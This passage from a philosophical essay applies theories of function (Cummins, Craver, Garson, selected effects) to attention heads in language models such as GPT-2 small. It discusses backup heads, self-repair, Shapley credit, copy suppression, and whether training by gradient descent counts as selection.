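The fourth concerns what Cummins called the program. A region on both sides of a mouse's brain stays active while the mouse prepares a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. Each side can therefore maintain the activity and restore the other. Studying one side alone would not have revealed this. Similarly, ablating heads one at a time would not have shown that the S-Inhibition Heads get the position of "John" from the Duplicate Token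 and Induction Heads.

None of these tests settles whether an account is *appropriate*. Even the single enormous formula that Millière and Buckner imagined would satisfy all four axioms. Palumbo and colleagues require a description that people can understand, but leave each field to judge what qualifies. Cummins's three measures are still the best guide, and the name circuit does well on them. Noticing a repeated word, passing on a position and copying a word are all much simpler than working out who receives a drink. None of them is a smaller version of that task, and they produce the right answer only in the right order.

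## Does a part have a function if the network works without it?

The left kidney's function is plainly to remove waste from the blood, although a healthy right kidney could do the job alone. Cummins used this example against Nagel, who had treated a part's function as something the system could not do without that part. The left kidney would become necessary only if something went badly wrong with the right one, and not even then if the patient had a kidney machine.

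Someone might reply that the pair of kidneys has this function and neither kidney has it alone. Cummins answered that, on this view, if scientists had at first known only about the left kidney, everything they said about its function would have been false. The reply also implies that a surgeon who removes the right kidney gives the left one a function it didn't have before.

Cummins's account avoids the problem because it explains the system by its parts. If a body has two working kidneys, we can infer that waste will leave the blood, without claiming that it would stay there if either kidney were missing. Similarly, many of the brain's mechanisms have a duplicate in the other hemisphere, and scientists can be confident about what one of these mechanisms does without knowing when the brain would need it.

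Ablation, however, tests whether a part is necessary. If a researcher ablates a head and GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary", the head wasn't necessary for that sentence, but it may still have a function. This matters because language models often have redundant parts.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known case is the name-completion circuit. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to write the right name. They picked the eight with the largest direct effect after the ablation and called them Backup Name Mover Heads. Before the ablation, only four of these closely resembled the Name Mover Heads, while two copied both names equally and two favoured the wrong name. Wang and colleagues guessed that this backup behaviour was caused by dropout, a training technique that switches off random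 parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and the outputs of later layers change in response.

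For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation should also disrupt later layers. After an ablation in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less.

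In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for many of their models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair after ablating many of the later heads, across several families of models, but it was incomplete and, for the same head, varied greatly from one token to the next. It sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed, so that ablating the head improved the prediction.

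Some of this compensation comes from rescaling rather than from another part substituting for the head. Just before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Ablating a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the division magnifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. A few neurons accounted for much of the remaining compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final layer, often offset a tenth of one head's direct effect by itself. Which neurons compensated depended on the text.

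### Repair or the loss of a brake

Some of the later components credited with "self-repair" may only be doing what they always do, rather than reacting to damage. Suppose a head adds 5 to a logit and a later neuron always subtracts 70% of whatever the head adds, for a net contribution of 1.5. If we ablate the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by 1.5 instead of 5. The measured self-repair is 3.5, even though the neuron follows the same rule as before. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the two Negative Name Mover Heads account for 39% of the compensation after researchers ablate the Name Mover Heads.

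Opposition of this kind is common in intact networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers in five of seven model families systematically reversed part of what the previous layer had written. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed too. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern can't explain its backup heads.

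A single ablation can't distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that always responds in proportion to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied a signal in steps. In four models that judged whether statements were true, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They weakened these neurons' signal, removed it and then reversed it. The contribution E of a later component to the right verdict was roughly a straight line:

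E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which opposes the signal and contributes more to the right verdict as the signal weakens. A component that responded only to a failure would instead give a flat line and then a bend. Of 81 directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at two others fairly well. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could be applied to fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights.

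Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an existing opposition. This explanation is convincing for the components that fit it, but three of the ten heads did not, and most of the evidence comes from one task. The directions in that task had also been chosen because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

The backup heads are also active in the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that these heads together added 0.57 to the logit difference before the Name Mover Heads were ablated and 1.68 afterwards. Rushing and Nanda also saw them copying names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. "Backup" therefore describes their role in one set of sentences, but elsewhere their role may be to copy names.

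A component that really did nothing until another failed would be a harder case. Cummins observed that something can be capable of pumping without ever functioning as a pump. Similarly, a silent backup could be capable of copying names, but an explanation of how the intact model predicts "Mary" could leave it out. The backup would have a function only relative to a different capacity, predicting "Mary" despite damage. Biologists have good reason to study how a body copes with losing a kidney, because this happens to people. Language models don't lose attention heads in normal use, so this second capacity is mostly relevant to researchers who ablate them.

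### Four explanations for a null result

If ablating component A changes nothing, A may be idle. It may have a duplicate, B, that was already doing the same work. B may instead take over only once A is ablated. Or A may matter only for inputs that the researcher didn't try, as k₃ and k₄ do in the thirteen-variable network.

An example shows the difference between a duplicate and a replacement. Suppose a network should output a signal s, which is either 0 or 1. In one network, A and B both pass on s, and the output is A + B capped at 1. In another, A passes on s, B computes ReLU(s − A), and the output is A + B. In the second network, B is 0 unless A is ablated, in which case B equals s. Ablating A alone doesn't change the output of either network.

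Three further experiments distinguish the four cases. The table shows whether ablating A does any harm in each.

| Component A | B held at its normal value | B already removed | Wider range of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| is idle | no | no | no |
| has a duplicate | no | yes | depends on B |
| has a replacement | yes | yes | depends on B |
| matters only elsewhere | no | no | yes |

Removing B before removing the component distinguishes a component that has a duplicate or a replacement from one that is idle or matters only on other inputs. Holding B at its normal value distinguishes a duplicate from a replacement, because a duplicate already supplies the signal while a replacement is still at 0. Only testing on new inputs can distinguish an idle component from one that matters on other inputs.

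The answer also depends on what we measure. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit for "Mary" and everything else favours "John" by 2. Either head alone is enough to make the model prefer "Mary", so the heads are duplicates if we measure only which name it prefers. But ablating one lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1, so each head still contributes to the size of the preference.

In practice, finding B is the hard part. Gong and colleagues prove that a silent backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations and the same null result, so researchers who only study each component separately in the intact model may be unable to tell them apart. Their method removes a known set of components and then measures how much the effect of ablating each remaining component grows. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.94 at picking out the eight backup heads,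 compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

They also ran the experiment in the table's first column. Ablating the Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, and holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered it by a further 0.57. So at least part of the compensation comes from the backups changing their outputs. For other groups of heads, the method's ranking usually agreed with the repair measured this way, but only weakly (the average correlation was 0.12).

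Researchers can sometimes detect a duplicate without knowing where the other one is. In the network with duplicates, removing A when s is 1 changes nothing, but setting A to 1 when s is 0 raises the output from 0 to 1. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two experiments differ by an interaction term, which measures how far A's effect depends on the rest of the network:

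effect of removing A = effect of restoring A + interaction

In this example, the equation is 0 = 1 + (−1). They found that negative interactions also hide the backup heads when researchers remove one head at a time. Restoring has the opposite weakness, since a component that needs others to be active does nothing when a researcher restores it alone. Restoring gave the Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads scores near zero. In GPT-2 medium, the two methods' rankings of heads had a correlation of only 0.15 on the name task, so it is worth running both.

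### Dividing the credit

Another response to redundancy is to remove components in many combinations and average the results. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, does this. Let v(S) be the network's performance when only the components in S are working. We add the components one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much each improves performance when it arrives:

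v(S with i) − v(S)

Component i's Shapley value is the average of this number over all the orders. The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing the total among the components that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, components that contribute equally get equal shares, a component that never adds anything gets nothing, and each component's share for two tasks combined is the sum of its shares for each task.

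Suppose A or B alone is enough for a performance of 1. Whichever is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each receives ½ when averaged over both orders. Ablating them one at a time would have given each a score of 0, wrongly suggesting that neither contributes to the performance.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning*, applied this method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight blocks called experts, and the model sends each token to two of them. The 256 experts have too many possible orders to try them all, so the researchers sampled 1,000, which took nearly nine days on one chip. One expert in the first layer was important for arithmetic, identifying languages and recalling capital cities. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, while removing the other seven in its layer did little harm.

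They then used the shares from arithmetic to decide which experts to remove while the model solved school maths problems. Removing the 70 experts with the smallest shares lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single expert with a large share. Removing the 40 with the largest shares lowered accuracy to zero. Many experts therefore seem redundant for this task, though they may matter for others.

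Training also affects how much redundancy a network has. In small networks that classified handwritten digits, Dixit and colleagues removed the 40 most important of 200 neurons. Accuracy fell to about 50% in ordinary networks, but to chance in networks whose training had penalised large weights, because those networks relied on fewer neurons.

A Shapley value measures a part's importance, and measures it better than a single ablation does when parts are redundant, but it is not a role function. The statement "Head 9.9 receives 20% of the credit" contains nothing about copying or names, and Dixit and colleagues say that their method doesn't show how a unit makes its contribution.

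The shares don't reveal how the components are organised either. The table compares three arrangements of A and B.

| Arrangement | A alone | B alone | Both | Share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| B replaces A if A fails | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual shares can't reveal redundancy, and suggest analysing interactions between pairs. In the table, subtracting the performance with each component alone from the performance with both gives −1 for the first two arrangements and 1 for the last, so the interaction would identify the case where both components are needed. It would not distinguish duplicates from a component and its replacement, because every combination of removals gives the same result in either arrangement. To distinguish those, researchers have to record what B does or hold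 it fixed.

A component's share of the credit can also change when its role does not. If either kidney alone could clear the blood, each would receive half the credit. Connecting a kidney machine that could also do the whole job would reduce the left kidney's share to a third, even if that kidney kept filtering exactly as before.

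## Can the same part have several functions?

On Cummins's definition, a part has a function for each capacity it helps to explain, so the same part can have several. A kidney, for example, removes waste from the blood, helps to control blood pressure, and makes a hormone that prompts the bone marrow to produce red blood cells. All three are functions of the kidney because each helps to explain something the body can do.

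A part can have several functions because one activity (φ) serves several capacities (ψ), or because the part performs several activities, as the kidney does. The heart illustrates the first case, since its pumping explains both how oxygen reaches the muscles and how a drug injected into the arm reaches the brain. Cummins noticed that stirring has different functions in different recipes, and even at different points in the same recipe. Likewise, an attention head that copies whatever word it attends to could contribute to fifty tasks through that one activity.

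### Tumours, rivers and circulatory noise

A common objection is that the definition counts too many effects as functions. Cummins himself raised the problem of the heart's contribution to "circulatory noise", and critics have added other examples. A mutated gene can help a tumour grow by attracting blood vessels to it, and rocks in a river can help widen its delta by changing where the water drops its silt. In both cases a part contributes to something a larger system does, so under the definition the gene and the rocks seem to have functions. Yet most people would deny that the gene is there to feed tumours, or that the rocks are there for anything.

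Cummins replied that talk of functions is appropriate only to the extent that the analysis behind it is interesting, by his three measures of simplicity, difference in type and organisation. He contrasted a synthesizer with a bell, whose organisation does so little to explain its sound that general laws would explain it just as well, and talk of functions adds nothing. In a footnote, he allowed that making a throbbing noise might be the heart's function relative to some analysis, and denied only that the trivial analysis was enough to support the claim.

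This reply works fairly well for the river, because the laws of flowing water explain most of what the rocks do and the "program" that connects them to the delta is short. But it doesn't exclude the tumour. A tumour's cells divide, evade the immune system and recruit a blood supply, and these activities have to work together for it to grow and spread. By Cummins's measures, an analysis of a tumour can be as good as an analysis of the circulatory system.

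It isn't obvious that a definition of function should exclude tumours. In a chapter of *Functions* (ed. Huneman, 2013), Craver points out that much of physiology is about how things go wrong. Calling a gene an oncogene describes it by its role in cancer, without implying that the gene survived because it causes cancer. A doctor who wants to stop a tumour needs to know what the gene does for the tumour. The objection is strong only if a function has to be something the part is supposed to do, for example because past selection favoured it, and Cummins never claimed this about functions.

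For neural networks, the more practical worry is that a researcher can define a capacity with only a set of prompts and a score. If we chose to study GPT-2 small's capacity to rate "John" above "Mary", the Negative Name Mover Heads would have the function of promoting that mistake. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) scored the heads of Llama 3.1 8B on their importance for eight "cognitive functions", including retrieval, maths calculation and decision making. Fewer than 7% of heads scored above 0.001, which suggests that these capacities depend on a small part of the model. But a different list would have given the same heads different functions. As an explanation, "decision making" has the same weakness as the "deception feature".

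### Who decides what a mechanism is for?

Craver accepts that functions depend on what somebody wants to know. A mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something, and on his view the investigator chooses what that is. The NMDA receptor, for example, is a protein that lets calcium into a neuron under certain conditions. It belongs to the mechanism that strengthens connections between neurons, and so to the mechanism for spatial memory. Researchers have also given it a role in chronic pain, programmed cell death and Huntington's disease. The phenomenon we choose to explain determines which other parts are relevant, and may even change how we divide the brain into parts.

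He calls this position perspectivalism. It covers uses that evolution played no part in, such as controlling a robotic device with signals from the motor cortex. Similarly, researchers who steer a language model may give a direction a use it never had in the unaltered model.

Our interests determine which behaviour we try to explain, but whether a system shows that behaviour, and whether a given part affects it, are empirical questions. If head 9.9 in GPT-2 small never affected the model's spelling, it would have no role in spelling, however much spelling interested us.

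*Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that this position creates a bigger problem for Craver than he admits. He also holds that a mechanism really has levels, with components below the wholes they make up, and that only things at the same level can causally interact. But to say which things in a mechanism interact, we must first decide which of their many causes and effects are relevant to its function. If that decision depends on our interests, then which things share a level also depends on our interests.

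In the paper's example, one neuron signals to another across a synapse. The two interact, so they are at the same level. But groups of neurons also produce electric fields, which can alter the timing of a neuron's firing. (Slow waves of activity have spread through hippocampal tissue that experimenters had cut to rule out synaptic transmission.) If we want to explain this effect, the field and the neuron it acts on are at the same level, and any neuron that helps to produce the field is one level down. The same two neurons can therefore be at the same level when we explain synaptic signalling and at different levels when we explain the effect of the field.

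The name circuit contains a similar case. Induction Head 5.5 affects S-Inhibition Head 7.3, so the two are at the same level. But head 5.5 relies on the Previous Token Heads, and we could group it with them into one component that locates repeated words. That component also affects head 7.3, so the component is at the same level as head 7.3, and head 5.5 is only a part of the component.

The objection seems correct, but its consequences are limited. Regrouping the heads changes no weights or ablation results. We have to give up the idea that a system has a single correct set of levels, much as pluralists about decomposition give up a single correct set of parts. The paper allows that parts, wholes and causal interactions could all be real without a single correct set of levels. One author would accept that levels depend on interests, while the other would look for an account of functions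 that doesn't depend on them.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, but it doesn't necessarily have several functions, because what a neuron responds to is different from what it contributes to the network.

Suppose a network has to recognise French, legal English and computer code using only two neurons. Neuron A is 1 for French and for legal English. Neuron B is 1 for legal English and for code. Otherwise they are 0. If no text is of two kinds at once, later neurons can recover all three:

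French = ReLU(A − B)

legal English = ReLU(A + B − 1)

code = ReLU(B − A)

A has two "meanings" but three roles. It signals French when B is inactive, it signals legal English when B is active too, and it keeps the network from labeling legal English as code. If we set A to zero, the network detects no French and labels legal English as code. A list of the texts that activate A would not have revealed the third role, because A is inactive whenever the text is code. All three roles depend on the same activity in A, which later neurons use in different ways.

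Ablation has trouble with this distinction too. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) ablated attention heads one at a time and measured how well the model could still distinguish pairs of images, such as a red square and a blue square. It counted a head as polysemantic if ablating it affected more than one property, such as colour and shape, by more than a set threshold. The count depends on the threshold and which properties the researchers test. It also can't distinguish a head that does two things from a head that does one thing that both colour and shape depend on. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), this problem appears to get worse as models grow, because larger models pack more into each head.

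*Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) proves that one head can't support both finding the smallest number in a list and finding the largest unless its vectors have many dimensions or its numbers are very precise, relative to the size of the problem. The proof assumes that the processing after the head is suitably restricted. A small head that contributes to many tasks is therefore more likely to be doing something they have in common, though the theorem covers only this pair of tasks.

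### Heads that work on more than one task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) provided the best early evidence of such sharing in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They first showed that GPT-2 medium, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, completes sentences about names with much the same circuit as the smaller model. They then gave it a task without names. Each prompt starts with an example question and its answer, then describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

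They used path patching on 1,000 prompts per task to compare the most important 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. Largely the same heads copied the answer, whether a name or a colour. The circuits differed mainly in how the model chose what to copy. A repeated name signals where the copying heads should *not* attend, while a repeated object helps them find the right colour. In the colour circuit, three heads that gather information from the question replaced three inhibition heads and a negative head.

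The copying heads therefore seem to have one φ that serves at least two ψs. "Name Mover" is a better description of the task in which researchers first found such heads than of what the heads do.

The four heads that dropped out are more puzzling. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but attended to right and wrong colours alike, and patching them slightly improved the model's performance. The negative head attended mostly to the first token and had little effect. When Merullo and colleagues forced all four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

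That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The negative head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours was bound to help, and that change alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The effect on the copying heads is better evidence. They attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the answer roughly tripled, as we would expect from the name circuit. So the inhibition heads can steer copying away from colours as well as names. But they don't do so usefully in the unaltered model, and steering is not their function relative to the colour task. Cummins similarly thought that if a freshwater organism moved to salt water, its contractile vacuole would probably lose its function, because the organism would no longer exercise the capacity that the vacuole explains.

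Newer models also reuse heads. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) modified heads to attend strongly to chosen words and checked whether translations improved. A few "general-purpose" heads, including 18.6 and 18.14 in EuroLLM 1.7B and 25.4 in EuroLLM 9B, were involved in several relations between words, linguistic phenomena and language pairs. The paper suggests that the outputs these heads write to the residual stream share some component. But as the colour task shows, a head that helps when researchers redirect its attention may not be helping in the unaltered model.

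### A head that lowers the right answer

Researchers have described head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads, in two ways. Wang and colleagues found that it lowers the logits of the names it attends to, including "Mary". *Copy Suppression* then studied the same head on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages meant to resemble GPT-2's training data.

When earlier components predict a word that is already in the text, head 10.7 attends to that word and lowers its logit. The paper calls this copy suppression. In "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love", and lowering its logit leaves more probability for "war".

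Part of the evidence comes from the weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes its own logit one of the ten that the head lowers most. The researchers also sampled cases from the 5% of predictions on which the head had the largest effect, and 80% of those cases met their criteria for copy suppression.

They then removed everything the head does *except* copy suppression. They kept its output only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from that output they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. If D measures how far the model's predictions move from the original, then:

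share explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head's direct effect averaged out)

The result was 76.9%, which leaves almost a quarter of the head's effect unexplained. The researchers also say they can't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will suppress a word. Their test is close to the replacement test still needed for head 9.9, although it filters the real output instead of computing a new one from the description.

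The first description was wrong if it means that the head's function is to oppose right answers. On ordinary text the head lowers the model's loss, because the words it suppresses are often wrong. It also opposes "Mary" less once researchers ablate the Name Mover Heads, which makes sense if it responds to the prediction of "Mary" rather than to "Mary" being the right answer. The negative head in GPT-2 medium attends to the repeated name, "John" in our example, and helps the model to prefer "Mary" by lowering the logit for "John".

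Or we could say the first description was right relative to a narrower capacity. On sentences like the one about Mary, head 10.7 does reduce the right name's lead, and we have to mention it to explain why the lead isn't larger. The general description also leaves out some of what happens on these sentences. *Copy Suppression* found that the Name Mover Heads influence the negative heads only partly through the direction that represents the predicted name.

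The second verdict better fits what Wang and colleagues measured, but it needs a restriction. A part that works against a capacity doesn't help to explain how the system has it, so head 10.7 has no function relative to preferring the right name. It does have one relative to something else, such as the *size* of that preference. The guess that the head helps the model hedge also pointed to a wider capacity, and it has some support. Removing the head's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident on average. *Copy Suppression* asks whether "calibration head" might be a better name, but the two names are compatible as descriptions of the trained model, because the head helps the model keep its confidence in check by suppressing copies.

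### Naming the capacity and the inputs

A claim about a function should therefore state what the part does, which capacity this helps to explain, and which inputs the claim covers. For head 10.7 we could write: "On web text, this head lowers the logits of words that earlier components predict and that have already appeared. This accounts for about 77% of its direct effect on the model's predictions and makes the model less overconfident." This is longer than the label "negative head", but readers can tell what evidence would count against it.

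When researchers repeat a short label for a function, they tend to leave out the conditions under which it applies. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) summarises copy suppression as reducing the prediction of a token that has appeared earlier in the text, but omits the condition that the model must already be predicting that token. Someone who knew only the summary would expect the head to reduce the prediction of every token that had appeared before.

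Researchers can also use the stated range of inputs to avoid refutation. If a description fails on new sentences, they can say it was only about the old ones, and so give the second verdict on head 10.7 for almost any mistake. It is better to say in advance where the description should hold, and to test it on text from outside the dataset that suggested it. Copy suppression does well by this standard. The researchers also compared heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where a model can predict the next token by copying what followed last time. Head 10.7 opposed this copying more than any other head in GPT-2 small, although the sequences contained no sentences about people.

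## Does it matter that nobody designed the parts?

Engineers at OpenAI decided that layer 10 of GPT-2 small would have twelve heads, but none of them planned for head 10.7 to suppress copies. Their intentions explain why the model has a head in that position, but not why the head suppresses copies. McClamrock gives a similar example from a car. The screw that adjusts the engine's idle speed is there because the car's designers wanted a way to adjust it, but its number of threads per inch is whatever the screw company happened to make.

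Cummins and Craver can both assign the head a function without appealing to anyone's intentions. In a footnote to his 1975 paper, Cummins acknowledged that people often identify a thing's function with what somebody designed it to do, or with its normal use. He thought this didn't help with the things whose functions scientists most want to analyse. Brains have no known designer, and social institutions and complex computers may not do what people intended. In a trained network, unlike the computers he had in mind, most components have no intended function at all. Craver's account of role functions also drops any appeal to adaptation, because it defines a part's role by how the part fits into a mechanism now, whatever process put it there.

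### What a part is supposed to do

Suppose a faulty disk replaces one of head 9.9's matrices with zeros, and the head can no longer copy names. Under Cummins's definition, a part can only have a function it is able to perform. The damaged head therefore no longer has the function of copying names, so it isn't failing to perform it. Most people would instead say that the head is broken, just as they would say that a heart has failed when it stops pumping.

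Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, lists three things that philosophers commonly want from a theory of function:

- It should separate functions from lucky accidents. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only breathing is its function.
- It should let a function explain why the part exists, as when biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies.
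- It should allow a part to have a function that it can't perform, as a broken arm does.

For the first demand, Cummins offered only a distinction between more and less interesting analyses. He rejected the second, and his definition doesn't meet the third.

### Functions from natural selection

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. In *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, Garson (2012) retells a well-known counterexample. A laboratory hose leaks poisonous gas, which knocks out every scientist who tries to fix the leak. The leak persists because it knocks out the scientists, but that is not its function.

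Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander each arrived at a stricter version in the 1980s. On their view, a part's function is the effect for which selection favoured it over some alternative. Selection didn't favour the leak over any alternative, so the leak has no function. Hearts have the selected-effect function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped, which helped the animals that had them to survive and reproduce. This function can explain why hearts exist without causation running backwards, since the pumping of earlier hearts explains the later ones. A heart that has stopped still has the function, because its history hasn't changed.

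McClamrock uses history in the same way to answer Cummins's pigeon example. If flying no longer helped pigeons survive, their wings would still be for flying, because flying helped their ancestors survive.

Cummins attacked the whole approach in *Neo-Teleology* (2002). He argued that selection requires variants, and that the variants usually have the same function. The wings that today's birds inherited mostly competed with slightly worse wings, which were also for flying. Having that function can't explain why the better wings spread, since the worse ones had it too. They spread because birds flew better with them. A trait may sometimes spread because it does something its rivals don't do at all, but Cummins thought this too rare to support a general theory.

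This is a good objection to the claim that wings spread because they had the function of flight. It is a weaker objection to the claim that flying explains why wings have their shape and muscles, since the variants differed in how well they flew. Differences in degree can also add up. Suppose a head's tendency to copy names grew from almost nothing in ten thousand tiny steps, each happening because a little more copying lowered the loss. The effects of copying would then explain why the head copies names at all, even though no step selected a head that copied over one that didn't.

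### Synapses that survive without reproducing

Millikan holds that only things produced by something like copying can have functions of the basic kind. Attention heads don't produce more attention heads during training, so they would not qualify. Synapses in the brain would not qualify either. Garson thinks this restriction has no good justification.

Garson's main example comes from experiments on kittens. In a normal cat, about 80% of the cells in the visual cortex respond to both eyes. When researchers covered one eye of newborn kittens for a few months, most of the cells came to respond only to the other eye. The active synapses must have driven out the inactive ones, rather than the inactive ones simply withering from disuse, because kittens that couldn't see with either eye kept roughly the normal proportion of cells that respond to both. He concludes that a surviving synapse has the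 function of carrying visual information, because doing so is why it survived and its rival did not.

Garson therefore defines a part's function as the activity that contributed to its "differential reproduction, or differential retention, within a population". The words "within a population" exclude cases such as rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones, but this doesn't make hardness a function, because one rock's survival normally makes no difference to another's. Rocks in a pile, however, may grind one another down. To deal with such cases, Garson borrows a measure called linkage, the share of all possible pairs whose members affect each other's chances. The higher the linkage, the more a group resembles a population. In a pyramid of ten rocks, only 18 of the 45 pairs are in contact, so the linkage is 0.4. When several synapses compete for one place on a muscle fibre, each affects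 the chances of all the others, so the linkage is close to 1.

Under Hebb's rule, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when one frequently activates the other. Garson denies that this strengthening creates a new function by itself, because it doesn't have to come at the expense of anything else.

### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) think training is similar enough to natural selection to give functions to a network's weights. Weights that reduce prediction errors tend to survive training, much as traits that help an animal reproduce tend to survive in a species. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) also holds that training preserves combinations of weights with the right effects and modifies the others. Both descriptions are plausible but omit details that matter for the comparison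 with natural selection.

Strictly speaking, gradient descent preserves very little, since it adjusts nearly every weight at every step. The weights most certain to stay the same are those with no effect on the loss, which simply keep their random starting values. Persistence is therefore a poor sign of usefulness. It is a better sign in training runs that use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

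w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here λ sets the amount of shrinkage. If ηλ is 0.0001, an idle weight falls to 37% of its starting size after 10,000 steps and to less than 0.01% after 100,000. A useful weight settles where the shrinkage and the pull of the loss cancel out, so it stays large because of what it does. Training retains something best described as a disposition, such as head 9.9's tendency to copy names. Garson allows for this when he suggests that learning by trial and error may consist in retaining one behavioural disposition over another.

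A population is harder to find. Engineers usually train one network at a time, and the derivative ∂L/∂w only estimates how the loss would change if a weight were slightly different. No network with that different weight has to exist and be discarded. Engineers do choose between whole models, and Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that such choices make AI systems products of selection at least as much as other artefacts are. But choosing a model doesn't select any particular attention head within it.

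The heads themselves may be rivals, though. Suppose heads A and B can both copy names, with strengths a and b, and the loss is ½(1 − a − b)², so it is lowest when the strengths add up to 1. Let each strength be the product of two weights that start out equal, as a simple stand-in for the product W_O W_V. A small step of gradient descent then changes a by approximately:

2η · a · (1 − a − b)

The formula for b is the same with b in place of the first a. Both heads therefore grow by the same percentage at each step, and they stop growing when the strengths add up to 1. If a starts at 0.01 and b at 0.001, they finish at about 0.91 and 0.09. Head B would have reached 1 if it had been trained without A, so A's growth limits B's.

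The heads of GPT-2 small would score much higher than the rocks on the linkage measure. All 144 heads contribute to the same prediction, so the two heads in each of the 10,296 pairs can affect each other's training, though for many pairs the effect must be tiny. The comparison with synapses is still imperfect, because training weakens B but doesn't eliminate it. Garson also offers his theory only for biological functions, so applying it to networks means extending it.

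Another difference is that mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, while gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this matters, because either process gives a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. Garson's work suggests more caution. He contrasts selection among synapses with "neural construction", in which the brain grows new connections where activity requires them, and he doesn't count construction by itself as such selection. Gradient descent resembles construction, since it builds up a useful head gradually instead of picking one from a random surplus.

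Garson's objection to Hebb's rule doesn't apply to gradient descent. Under Hebb's rule, a connection grows stronger whenever it is active, whether or not the activity does any good, so it merely perpetuates itself, like the leaking hose. Gradient descent strengthens a connection only if doing so is expected to lower the loss. Garson also says that competing synapses need not have arisen at random, so the fact that training is directed doesn't rule out functions.

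A subtler difficulty is that gradient descent changes a weight because of an effect that the new value *would* have, while selected-effect functions depend on what earlier versions of a part actually did. The example of the two heads partly answers this. The change in a is proportional to a, so head A becomes better at copying because it already copies a little. If both its weights were exactly zero, it would never start copying.

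Reductions in the loss can be credited to single components, and more precisely than in natural selection, where a useless trait can spread because it accompanies a useful one. One small gradient descent step lowers the loss by roughly the learning rate η times the sum of the squared derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Adding up the terms for one attention head's weights gives that head's share of the improvement.

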